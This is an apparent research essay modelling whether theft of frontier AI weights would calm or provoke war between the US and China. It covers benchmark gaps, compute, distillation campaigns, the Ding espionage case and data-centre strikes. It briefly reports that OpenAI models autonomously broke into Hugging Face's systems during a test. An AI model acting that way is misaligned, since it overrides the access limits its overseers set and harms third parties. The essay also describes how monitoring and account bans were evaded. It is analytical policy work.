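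A thief can overtake its victim if it has more chips to run the stolen model on, or better engineers to develop it. China, the most likely thief at present, seems to have fewer chips than the United States. Anthropic, an American developer with an interest in the question, says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, China steals both weights and methods but never quite closes the gap, because it lacks computing power. Delaney makes the same point as an objection to his own argument, saying that China might not be competitive even with identical models. In that case, a theft would only partly relieve China's fear. A thief would be more likely to overtake its victim if China took the lead in models and the United States, still ahead in chips, stole a Chinese model.

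### What the leader stands to lose

A theft that would have calmed the rival before the leader had a monopoly gives the leader a reason for war once it has one. The rival compares the theft with a future in which the leader has a monopoly, while a leader that already has the monopoly compares the theft with keeping it. Suppose the leader's chance of winning has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 and a theft would bring it back to 0.5. The rival's gain from waiting is then 0.30, so the leader attacks.

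Bas and Coe show that a leader with a monopoly may tolerate a rival that will draw level but fight one that will overtake it. In one of their examples, the leader wins a war with probability 0.75 while only it has the technology and 0.5 once both sides have it, and the rival has a 25% chance of catching up each year. There is no war in this case, but the leader attacks if the 0.5 is lowered to 0.35, so that the rival ends up stronger.

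A rival that foresees such an attack may decide to strike first, before anyone has the technology. Proposition 5 in Bas and Coe covers this earlier period. Let p₀ be the rival's chance of winning a war today, and let E be the change in that chance that it expects by next year, which is negative if the future favours the leader. S is the amount by which the rival expects to do better than its war value if the technology arrives next year, and it is zero in any future that leads to war. The rival attacks if

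p₀ − c_R − δE/(1 − δ) > 1 + δS.

War is therefore more likely when the expected shift is lopsided, and when the rival expects a war later anyway. Earlier models left out the second condition because they allowed power to shift in only one direction. In those models, the side gaining power never wanted to fight, so the other side had no future attack to fear.

One of Bas and Coe's examples is a hard case for the view. The rival has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today. That chance would fall to 0.15 if only the leader had the technology, rise to 0.85 if only the rival had it, and be 0.5 if both did. Each year the leader has a 20% chance of getting the technology and the rival has a 10% chance. Once the leader has it, the rival has a 25% chance each year of catching up, by theft or by its own work. With δ at 0.9 and war costing each side 0.1 a year, the left side of the condition is 1.067 and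 the right side is 1.036, so the rival attacks before either side has the technology.

Suppose better security lowers the rival's yearly chance of catching up from 25% to 18%. The leader would no longer go to war to protect its monopoly. That raises S from 0.04 to 0.40 and the right side to 1.36, so the rival waits. Making theft harder prevents the war in this case because the prospect of theft was causing it.

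The calming effect is missing from this example because a leader that expects a theft uses the threat of war to get more from the rival beforehand. These concessions cancel out whatever the rival later gains from the theft, so a higher chance of theft does not improve the rival's prospects.

The result changes if the theft comes too quickly for the leader to respond. Suppose the rival steals the technology within the same year in one in ten of the cases where the leader alone would have had it. The expected shift is then less lopsided, and some futures that led to war now lead to a settlement. The left side falls to 1.010, the right side rises to 1.068, and the rival waits, even with the 25% chance of catching up later.

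Bas and Coe expect that governments will rarely fight over a new technology before anyone has it, unless both sides already know roughly what it will do. Most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly, so a government with no other information would assume that the next one will too. Governments have never seen ASI in use, which supports the commenters' doubt that they would fight over it in advance.

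### When neither side would attack

A leader with the kind of advantage Delaney describes might already be taking everything. It could not then demand more to make up for a future theft, so the chance of theft would improve the rival's prospects. Suppose the two states are evenly matched today, but from next year the leader would be certain to win a war and would take the whole prize. Each year after that, the rival has some chance of stealing the model, after which they split the prize evenly and permanently. As before, δ is 0.95 and the rival can have the whole prize this year if it waits.

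| Share that war destroys (d) | Yearly chance of theft needed for the rival to wait | Highest chance the leader would tolerate | Range in which neither attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 3.5% | None |
| 0.3 | 9% | 8% | None |
| 0.4 | 6% | 21% | 6% to 21% |
| 0.5 | 4% | Any | Above 4% |

If war would destroy fairly little of the prize, no chance of theft satisfies both sides. If the chance is low, the rival has no real hope of ending the leader's monopoly. If it is high, the leader will attack as soon as it has the monopoly, and the rival can foresee this. As war becomes more destructive, the rival will accept a smaller chance of theft and the leader will tolerate a larger one. When war would destroy half the prize, the leader prefers sharing to fighting, and theft can remove the commitment problem by ending the monopoly.

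Expected theft can also make a promise of restraint easier to believe, because the promise does not have to last forever. Patell and Guest note that a country expecting to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

Their formal appendix also shows how a leader's fear that its rival will catch up can have the opposite effect. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 1 from domination but lose 1.3 for breaking a promise of restraint, and would lose 0.2 from war. If it expects to lose only 0.1 by leaving its advantage unused while the rival catches up, it makes the promise and keeps it. If it expects to lose 0.3, it prefers immediate war and refuses to promise. Because a restrained leader would make the promise in both cases, the rival concludes from the refusal that the leader is aggressive, and attacks.

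Burdette and Demelash judge that a war to preserve a monopoly is more likely than a war to prevent one, which suggests that the leader's fear of losing its monopoly may often be the stronger motive. Better security, which the leader would usually prefer to war, can also give the rival a reason to attack. Suppose war would destroy 40% of the prize and the yearly chance of theft is 10%, so that neither side attacks. Halving that chance would be worth more than one and a half years' prizes to the leader once it had its monopoly. But at 5%, the rival would attack rather than wait. The leader could promise to leave its model poorly guarded, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once the danger of an attack had passed.

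Delaney does not recommend letting rivals steal models. In his Cipher Brief opinion piece, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, he warns that stolen models could strengthen China's military.

For theft to keep the peace, both sides must also expect it to succeed. The prospect of theft will not reassure a rival that doubts its spies or its ability to use what they steal, and a leader that does not believe the theft has worked will refuse an even split. The leader must also conclude that preventing the theft, whether by force or by better security, is not worthwhile.

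## How far and how fast stolen weights would move a rival

Whether a theft would calm a rival or provoke a leader depends on how much power the rival could get from the stolen model. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and δ is 0.95, a theft that takes effect within a year rules out a deal only if it raises the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to about 0.58. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its military strength, the rival would have to go from less than half the leader's strength to nearly 1.4 times as much. The stolen model would therefore have to more than triple the rival's strength relative to the leader's.

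A stolen copy can do no more than the original, so theft can improve a rival's AI by at most the gap between the leader's best model and the rival's own. How much the rival gains from that improvement depends on its chips and engineers, and on how long the copy stays better than anything the rival could build.

### The gap a theft could close

CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI included some private tests, which developers can't prepare a model for as easily, and its staff did not choose tests based on the results. Its overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a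 typical task.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. More recent estimates are lower. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Parekh (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in the newsletter article *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that in October 2026 DeepSeek researchers internally estimated the gap at three to six months.

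In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), it "all but erased" the American lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* (2026) reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thought the model had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead. In one independent ranking, Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

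*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing centres, found a much wider gap in hacking. The centres gave models 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses and asked them to develop attacks. The best American models gained the ability to hijack the target in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

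The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on which ability matters. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, which suggests that a theft would gain a rival little. The hacking results, however, suggest that a theft could let a rival do things its own models cannot do at all.

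These figures compare released models, but a thief might take an unreleased one. Covino and Delaney, in The Cipher Brief, called the theft of such models the real risk to American interests. According to a 2026 forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models…*, Anthropic already had its Mythos model in February, and counting it would widen the gap from under two months to about six. Stealing an unreleased model may therefore put a rival several months further ahead than stealing a released one.

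### From a copied file to a working model

After copying the weights, the thief has to get the model running properly. When CAISI's staff set up DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, they used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of its published test results to check that they had made no mistakes. A thief with an unreleased model would lack recommended settings and test results to check against, unless it also stole them from the developer.

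A rival that stole a model's weights would also need suitable chips. Google runs its models largely on chips it designed itself, so a thief would have to rewrite a lot of software to run them on anything else. A model that already runs on Nvidia chips would be easier to use, and leading Chinese developers seem to have some of Nvidia's best chips despite American export limits. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) reports that the weights of six Chinese models released since April contain numerical patterns that match Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

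China has plenty of engineers who could get a stolen model to run well. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained one entirely on Chinese chips. With that much experience available, the work would probably take weeks or a few months. But a government that wanted to keep the theft secret could let only a few of those engineers work on the model.

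Running many copies is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. If the stolen model is the same size, 22 of Huawei's 910C chips, with 128 gigabytes of memory each, could hold one copy, or 44 with as much memory again for work in progress. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and chip sales that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 105,000 of these chips in operation. At 44 chips per copy, the site could hold about 2,400 copies, each able to handle many tasks at once.

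That would be more than enough for an intelligence agency, but not for a country trying to match its rival's research or economy. Cottier and Bye estimate that the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing power of the Huawei one. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five to one. The gap is wider in new production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's chips to provide roughly one twenty-fifth of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

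Smuggling makes up part of the difference. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts each, that is around a million chips. Together they might match Colossus 2, but they belong to many owners.

Advanced chips have become harder for Chinese users to access in the past month. Parekh describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for data centres in five countries if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot got most of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and used it to train Kimi K3. Before the rule took effect, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips already cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

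Military use takes longer still. DeepSeek's breakthrough model came out in January 2025, and Just Security cites research that has since found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on the company's models. But after a contract is signed, soldiers still have to learn to use the system. If that takes a year, a model stolen for the purpose will be well out of date when they are ready, though they could switch to a newer one.

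### Eight months behind, with a tenth of the copies

Suppose the rival is eight months behind and steals the leader's best model. The leader runs 100,000 copies and the rival can run 10,000, which is between the five-to-one and 25-to-one ratios above. Each copy attempts one task a day. The first two rows of the table use CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last row uses the browser tests, with Kimi K3 as the rival's own model.

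| Type of task | Leader solves per day | Rival solves with its own model | Rival solves with the stolen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions | 96,000 | 9,000 | 9,600 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 71,000 | 3,200 | 7,100 |
| Complete attacks on browser software | 48,800 | 0 | 4,900 |

The theft barely improves the rival's results on the science questions, because its own model can already answer most of them. The theft multiplies the number of hacking puzzles the rival solves by 2.2, but the leader still solves ten times as many. Even if the theft raised the rival's entire military strength by the same factor, its chance of winning a war would rise from 0.3 to 0.49, and a deal would still be possible. The real change would be smaller, because military strength depends on many things other than AI, and because nuclear weapons limit what a stronger army can achieve.

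The last row is harder to interpret because the rival gains a new ability. If a single working attack were enough to shut down a power grid, being able to make only a tenth as many attacks would hardly matter.

The advantage also wears off. Suppose the rival needs two months to get its copy running, and its own models become as good as the copy eight months after the theft. The leader keeps improving its models, so the copy is two months behind when it starts running and falls another month behind each month. The theft helps the rival for six months, a great deal at first and then less and less.

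Epoch AI's index of the best models' abilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rival can gain at most about 9 points from eight months of progress. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points. The rival could extend the advantage by training its copy further or by stealing again.

A short-lived advantage can be at least as dangerous as a lasting one. Suppose a theft raised the rival's chance of winning to 0.7 for one year, after which it fell back to 0.3. During that year the rival would be the declining power. War would be worth 11.2 to it, while peace could be worth no more than 9.36, because the leader could not credibly promise to keep making concessions after regaining its advantage. The rival would attack, and a leader that foresaw this would attack before the rival could use the copy. If the rival's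 chance rose only to 0.49, war during that year would be worth about 7.8 to it, and both sides could wait. Because models go out of date quickly, a small theft matters less, but a thief that has gained a lot has a reason to attack before its advantage fades.

### What distillation has already passed on

The distillation campaigns disclosed in February 2026 show how much a rival can take from a model without copying its weights. According to Just Security, Anthropic named three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, and concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot also targeted tool use, along with multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek targeted reasoning too, and used Claude to grade answers while training its own model.

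Commercial go-betweens supplied the more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One ran over 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the companies' questions with unrelated requests to hide the pattern, and replaced banned ones within hours. OpenAI and Google also reported attempts to extract their models' abilities.

Outsiders cannot easily measure what the companies gained from the exchanges, though they can count them. The best available estimate comes from the discussions at DeepSeek that Parekh describes. Researchers there thought that the gap of three to six months could grow to nine if distillation became impossible, which would make distillation worth three to six months. This is a rough internal guess that reached the public at third hand. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts do not regard distillation as the only explanation for China's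 progress, and it points to the companies' efficiency.

If the guess is about right, distillation reduces the value of a theft. Stealing the best released model gains a rival at most three to six months if it is that far behind, compared with up to nine months if it is nine behind. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more strictly since September. If they succeed, the leader will be further ahead, but a theft will cause a larger and more sudden shift in power.

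### Abilities that appear within one generation

A model that is only a few months ahead can still have an ability that changes what a state can do. In the browser tests, models earned credit for each stage they reached on the way to a complete attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing one, so it made partial progress that a better model could have turned into working attacks. A rival that relied on Kimi K3 could have gone from completing no attacks to completing about half of them by stealing one of the best American models.

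UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. A rival could make up for the lower reliability by trying again, since ten attempts with a one-in-ten chance will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. But the simulation imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, and on a real network the failed attempts might warn the victim.

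Hacking of this kind does not need many chips either. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At the highest price that DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro, $3.48 per million tokens, an attempt would cost at most $348, and a thousand attempts less than $350,000. A stolen model might cost several times as much to run, but even then, a chip shortage that would severely slow a research programme would barely affect hacking on this scale.

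The simulation was easier than a real attack in other ways too. Nobody was defending the network, and its designers had included a way to attack it. Even so, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

Rivals may also reach such abilities soon without stealing anything. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was the best open model at hacking in June, completed an average of 11 steps of the same attack, and Kimi K3 reached 17 a month later. The leader also has each ability first, so it can find weaknesses in its own networks and, if it works fast enough, repair them before the rival finds them.

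Cryptography could be a more worrying example. Suppose an unreleased model could find a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects internet messages. A rival that stole the model might find the weakness first and keep it secret. If the rival could then read another government's messages, that one discovery might be worth more than thousands of routine tasks.

The thief's advantage might last only until the leader found the same weakness and changed its systems. But the thief could also read messages it had already intercepted and stored, which no later change would protect.

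### A stolen AI researcher

A rival would gain the most by stealing a model that could do nearly all the work of AI research, though the rival would still need chips to run experiments and train new models.

Suppose the leader has such a model and needs another eight months to build a far more powerful successor. The rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power and is eight months behind. If research speed is proportional to computing power, the rival will need 40 months to build the successor once it has an AI researcher of its own. If speed rises only with the square root of computing power, it will need 18.

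| How research speed depends on computing power | Leader finishes | Rival finishes after a theft | Rival finishes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | Month 8 | Month 40 | Month 48 |
| With the square root | Month 8 | Month 18 | Month 26 |

The theft saves the rival eight months in both cases, and the leader still finishes first if it continues at full speed. But the leader might want to slow down to test its models more carefully or to negotiate with the rival. In the square-root case, it could delay for up to 18 months without losing its lead, but a theft would cut that to 10. Neither government would know these numbers, and a leader that feared it had only two or three months to spare might give up testing or consider an attack.

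An eight-month gap would also be much larger if AI researchers made the leader's progress five times as fast. The rival would be missing the equivalent of 40 months of today's progress, or about 47 points on Epoch AI's index instead of 9. A single theft could then transfer more ability than three years of work produces now. The stolen copy would also go out of date five times as fast, unless the rival had enough chips to keep improving it.

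### What stolen plans leave out

Stolen plans have often helped the thief less than expected, which is the main historical reason to expect a small jump. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that modern weapons have become so complex that even very good espionage does not let a country reproduce them. Before the First World War, Germany quickly learned to build battleships like Britain's because its industry already had most of the necessary skills. China tried hard to match American stealth fighters, partly through cyber espionage, but its engineers struggled for years to produce a good enough engine. Much of the knowledge they lacked came from years of trial and error and was not in any document.

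A copied model works as well as the original on any suitable computer, whereas a stolen engine drawing is useful only to someone who can build the engine. The model's weights already contain the results of the developer's long experience, so the thief can use them without understanding how they were produced. China's difficulties with jet engines are therefore poor evidence that it would have trouble using a stolen model.

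The thief would also need chips, which are among the most difficult products in the world to make. Huawei's output shows how far behind a determined country can remain in making them. A stolen model is therefore most useful for work that needs only the file and a modest number of chips, such as breaking into networks or looking for flaws in cryptography. AI research seems more likely than either of these to triple a country's strength, but a rival with few chips would benefit least from using its copy for that.

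## Whether a theft would be noticed in time and what an attack could still achieve

Even if a stolen model could triple a rival's strength, the leader could prevent that shift by force only if it learned of the theft before the rival put the copy to use. It would also need a target whose loss would keep the rival from using the copy.

### How thefts have come to light

Google took nineteen months to discover the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, began copying confidential files in May 2022. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method helped him get past Google's system for monitoring and logging data transfers. By May 2023, when these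 uploads stopped, he had taken more than 500 files.

Ding uploaded more files on 2 December 2023, and this time Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer later that month.

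Google found the earlier uploads only because Ding had pitched his own AI start-up to investors in Beijing. The company learned of the pitch a month later, on 29 December, after what The Wire China describes as a tip. It then searched his network history, which already contained the evidence. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) adds that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December, so that he seemed to be in the office while he was in China. Investigators took longer to establish how much he had taken. A second indictment, in February 2025, raised the number of files to over 1,000, according to the US Department of Justice. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

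Ding took designs for chips and data centres, not model weights. Weights should be harder to take unnoticed. RAND points out that the files are so large that companies can more easily monitor or block attempts to copy them. A thief could reduce the risk of being noticed by copying slowly, but at 50 gigabytes a day, a five-terabyte model would take 100 days, which is long enough for a company to replace the model with a better one.

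How likely a company is to stop the thief depends on who the thief is. RAND's five security levels rank companies by the strongest attackers they could probably keep out:

- level 1: amateurs
- level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- level 3: criminal groups and insiders
- level 4: routine operations by the most capable states
- level 5: those states' highest-priority operations

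A government that expected a model to change the balance of power would presumably make stealing it a top priority, so a company below level 5 would probably fail to stop the theft. The ratings behind the levels are rough averages of expert opinion, because hardly any thefts of weights are known.

RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The public learned of both because people put the weights online, which a spy would have no reason to do. As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This year's official accusations have mostly concerned distillation, which the NSA, CISA and FBI trace back to at least late 2024. In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of China's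 apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which thought that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights. Nobody has published proof of this, but if it is true, the victims either do not know or have chosen not to tell anyone.

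A company that detects an intrusion may also not know who was responsible. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Lawfare, the source became public five days later, when OpenAI revealed that its models had done it during a test. A rival state would be very unlikely to admit responsibility, and a leading state that wanted to respond with force would have to be confident that it had identified the right culprit.

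### What a strike could destroy

Even if the leader were sure who stole the model, it could not get the file back, because the weights of a leading model fit on a few hard drives and the thief could keep copies in many places. An attack could hit only the data centres that run the model, their power supply, and the people who operate them. China has too many capable AI engineers for the loss of a few to matter much, so the practical targets are chips and electricity.

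A uranium enrichment plant is a better target than a stolen model. It contains thousands of centrifuges that are hard to make and that few suppliers will sell, and a state that depends on the plant cannot build a bomb until it has produced enough enriched uranium. Destroying the plant can therefore set a weapons programme back by years. The nearest nuclear equivalent of a stolen model is a hidden stock of enriched uranium, which the state would still have after losing the plant.

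Theft also lets a rival skip the stage of AI development that is easiest to bomb. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, says that training can take a cluster of more than 100,000 chips and may soon need a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Running a finished model takes about half the power of a training site. Each copy of the model can also work without the others, so the rival can spread them over many ordinary data centres.

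In the earlier example, the rival ran 10,000 copies, which would fill about four sites the size of Huawei's large one. If a strike destroyed nine-tenths of the chips, the remaining 1,000 copies could still produce about 490 complete attacks on browser software a day, compared with none from the rival's own model. A strike could therefore badly damage a research programme that needed most of the country's chips, but it would do little to stop hacking.

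Until this year, there was little evidence of how well data centres withstand military attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Georgia Tech calls these the first deliberate wartime attacks on commercial data centres. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* says two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* identifies the weapons as Shahed drones, which are cheap and fairly slow, and describes significant disruption to financial and other services.

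About a month later, Amazon was still saying that its Emirati region could not reliably support customers, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports that another Iranian strike, on 1 April, caused a temporary disruption, and quotes Iran's Revolutionary Guards as saying that the sites supported enemy military and intelligence operations. Iran also lost a data centre when a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one belonging to a state bank in Tehran.

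These strikes show that a few drones can put a large data centre out of action for weeks. They are a weaker guide to preventive war against a nuclear power, because the war had already begun, the sites were within easy range, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. Iran was also trying to interrupt services, whereas a leader trying to keep a stolen model out of use would have to find nearly every place that could run it.

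A leader would also have to expect retaliation against its own data centres. The United States has much more AI computing power than China, so it has far more to lose if such attacks become normal.

### The proposal to strike Chinese data centres

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the think tank CNAS, considers attacks on Chinese data centres in its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He asks what the United States should do if China were about to build AGI first, or had already done so, rather than if a model were stolen. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as noting that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. But the report's main recommendations are more cautious than the headlines. They call for an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and for better ways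 to track progress towards AGI. According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, Stokes regards strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

Strikes make more sense in Stokes's scenario, where a state is still training its first AGI, than after a theft. Training depends on a few very large sites, and losing them would stop the work, but a thief already has the finished model. Even in that scenario, the attacker might not know when to act. Stokes warns that AGI may not arrive in a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival.

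Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. On the view that theft can end a monopoly, a lagging country that expected to succeed would have less reason to bomb the leader. If the United States did get a copy, China would have to decide whether to attack the American data centres that could run it.

### An attack that only buys time

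Powell's model assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. That is why, in the first example, the leader preferred war, worth 11.2, to a peace worth at most 9.36. Suppose instead that an attack only delays the theft's effect by T years and permanently destroys a share x of the prize. Suppose too, generously, that the leader gets everything that remains until the delay ends, and 0.44 of it afterwards. With δ at 0.95, the attack is worthwhile if

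(1 − x)(20 − 11.2 × 0.95^(T+1)) > 9.36.

The table shows how much destruction the leader could accept for delays of different lengths.

| Delay | Largest share of the prize that the attack could destroy and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 3 years | 14% |
| 5 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 31% |

A war that destroyed a fifth of the prize, as in most of the earlier examples, would therefore have to delay the shift by almost five years to be worthwhile. Attacking a centrifuge plant might cause a delay that long, but attacking data centres would probably gain much less time. The delay might be a few weeks if the rival could move its copies to surviving sites, or a year or more if it had to replace several hundred thousand chips under export limits. Against a nuclear power, even a year's delay is worth little, because a 5% risk of a nuclear war that destroyed everything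 would cancel out nearly all of the benefit.

The leader would face the same choice again when the delay ended. The second attack would be harder, because a rival that had lost its largest data centres would spread out its remaining chips or put them underground.

The benefit is smaller still if the rival would soon have caught up anyway. If its own work would have brought it to the same strength eight months later, keeping it from using the stolen copy gains the leader at most eight months. The attack is then worthwhile only if it destroys less than 4% of the prize. To gain more time, the leader would have to destroy the chips the rival uses for its own research. But the leader could have gained that extra time by attacking before the theft, so the theft would be only part of its reason for war.

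### How much time is left

The leader also loses time to respond while it is unaware of the theft, because it has no reason to fight over the theft once the shift in power is complete.

The next table applies the delays in the Ding case to a theft of weights. Google noticed Ding's last upload in about a week, but it found the main series of uploads almost eight months after it ended and nineteen months after it began. The last two columns show how far ahead of the rival's own models the stolen copy would still be when it came into use, depending on the gap at the time of the theft.

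| Time the rival needs to use the copy | Time left if the leader learns after a week | After 8 months | After 19 months | Copy's remaining advantage (8-month gap) | Copy's remaining advantage (3-year gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 weeks | None | None | 6 months | 34 months |
| 6 months | Almost 6 months | None | None | 2 months | 30 months |
| 24 months | Almost 2 years | 16 months | 5 months | None | 12 months |

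A slow thief gives the leader more warning and may also give it better targets. A rival that is short of chips has to build large new data centres, which satellites can see, and losing one just before it opened would waste all the time spent on it. But with today's gap of eight months or less, a thief that needed two years would end up with an obsolete model, so the leader could let it finish.

A preventive attack makes sense only if the leader learns of the theft before the copy is in use and the copy is still well ahead of the rival's own models at that point. If the rival is eight months behind, both conditions can hold only if the leader discovers the theft within a few months and acts very quickly. They are easier to meet if the rival is several years behind, which might happen if it has few chips and weak developers of its own, or if the leader's AI has begun to speed up the leader's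 research.

A leader that expects to learn of thefts too late might be tempted to attack on suspicion. How sure it should be of a theft before attacking depends on what the attack would achieve. Suppose an attack would destroy 2% of the prize, and that without a theft the leader could keep 0.76 of the prize each year. If the attack would prevent the shift permanently, the leader should attack once it thinks a theft is about 5% likely. If the attack would delay the shift by a year, the threshold is 48%, and if it would delay it by eight months, 65%. Because a stolen model is hard to destroy, a mistaken war is less likely, as long as leaders understand how little an attack would achieve.

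## What past transfers of weapons technology and recent war games show

Governments that considered preventive war often misjudged how soon a rival would gain a new weapon. Nobody is known to have gone to war over a stolen AI model, so the closest evidence comes from the spread of muskets and nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe use three such cases to illustrate their 2012 model, in which a rival has some chance each year of acquiring a new technology. Two further cases are the 2003 Iraq war, fought over a weapons programme that did not exist, and Pakistan's enrichment plant, part of a programme that began with a theft.

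### Muskets in New Zealand

In the early nineteenth century, European ships began to visit the northern coast of New Zealand regularly, and the Maori tribes there traded for muskets. Earlier fighting between tribes had usually been local and brief. With muskets, the northern tribes raided far to the south, where people had no guns, and destroyed, enslaved or drove out many of the communities they attacked. These conflicts, known as the Musket Wars, lasted almost thirty years and by some estimates cut the Maori population by more than a quarter.

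The armed tribes could expect a large shift in power against them soon. A tribe without muskets could not make up for them with extra warriors, but Europeans would sell muskets to anyone with goods to trade. Nobody could predict where the next ship would land or stop the nearest tribe from trading with it. War was also easier for the attackers, who could shoot from a distance and live on potatoes, another European import, during long raids.

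Suppose muskets gave a tribe a 0.9 chance of winning, falling to 0.5 once its neighbours had them too, and war cost each side 0.05 a year. With δ at 0.9, the condition in Bas and Coe holds if the neighbours have more than about a 6% chance each year of getting muskets, and the real chance was surely much higher.

They conclude that the wars were preventive, though they quote no chief who explained a raid that way. The tribes had long-standing rivalries, and some may simply have used a new weapon to settle them. In the model, a tribe sure of keeping its advantage would have demanded tribute instead of fighting, but real raiders might have attacked anyway.

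The case fits the view that a leader with a monopoly is the more likely attacker. But the southern tribes could do little harm in return, whereas a nuclear-armed state that stole an AI model could do a great deal.

### The American atomic monopoly

In a private note of June 1946, President Truman imagined building up a large stock of atomic bombs and using one on Stalin. Only the United States had such bombs, and senior members of his administration seriously considered attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own. They expected a Soviet bomb to cause a large shift in power. It would remove a major American advantage, make America's weak conventional forces in Europe a more serious problem, and expose the United States to a surprise attack.

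Through the middle and late 1940s, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most likely test an atomic bomb by 1953, with a low probability of a test in 1951 or 1952. Some influential analysts expected a much longer wait. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. The Americans had very little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated their own. Some analysts also wrongly believed that the United States controlled the supply of material for bombs.

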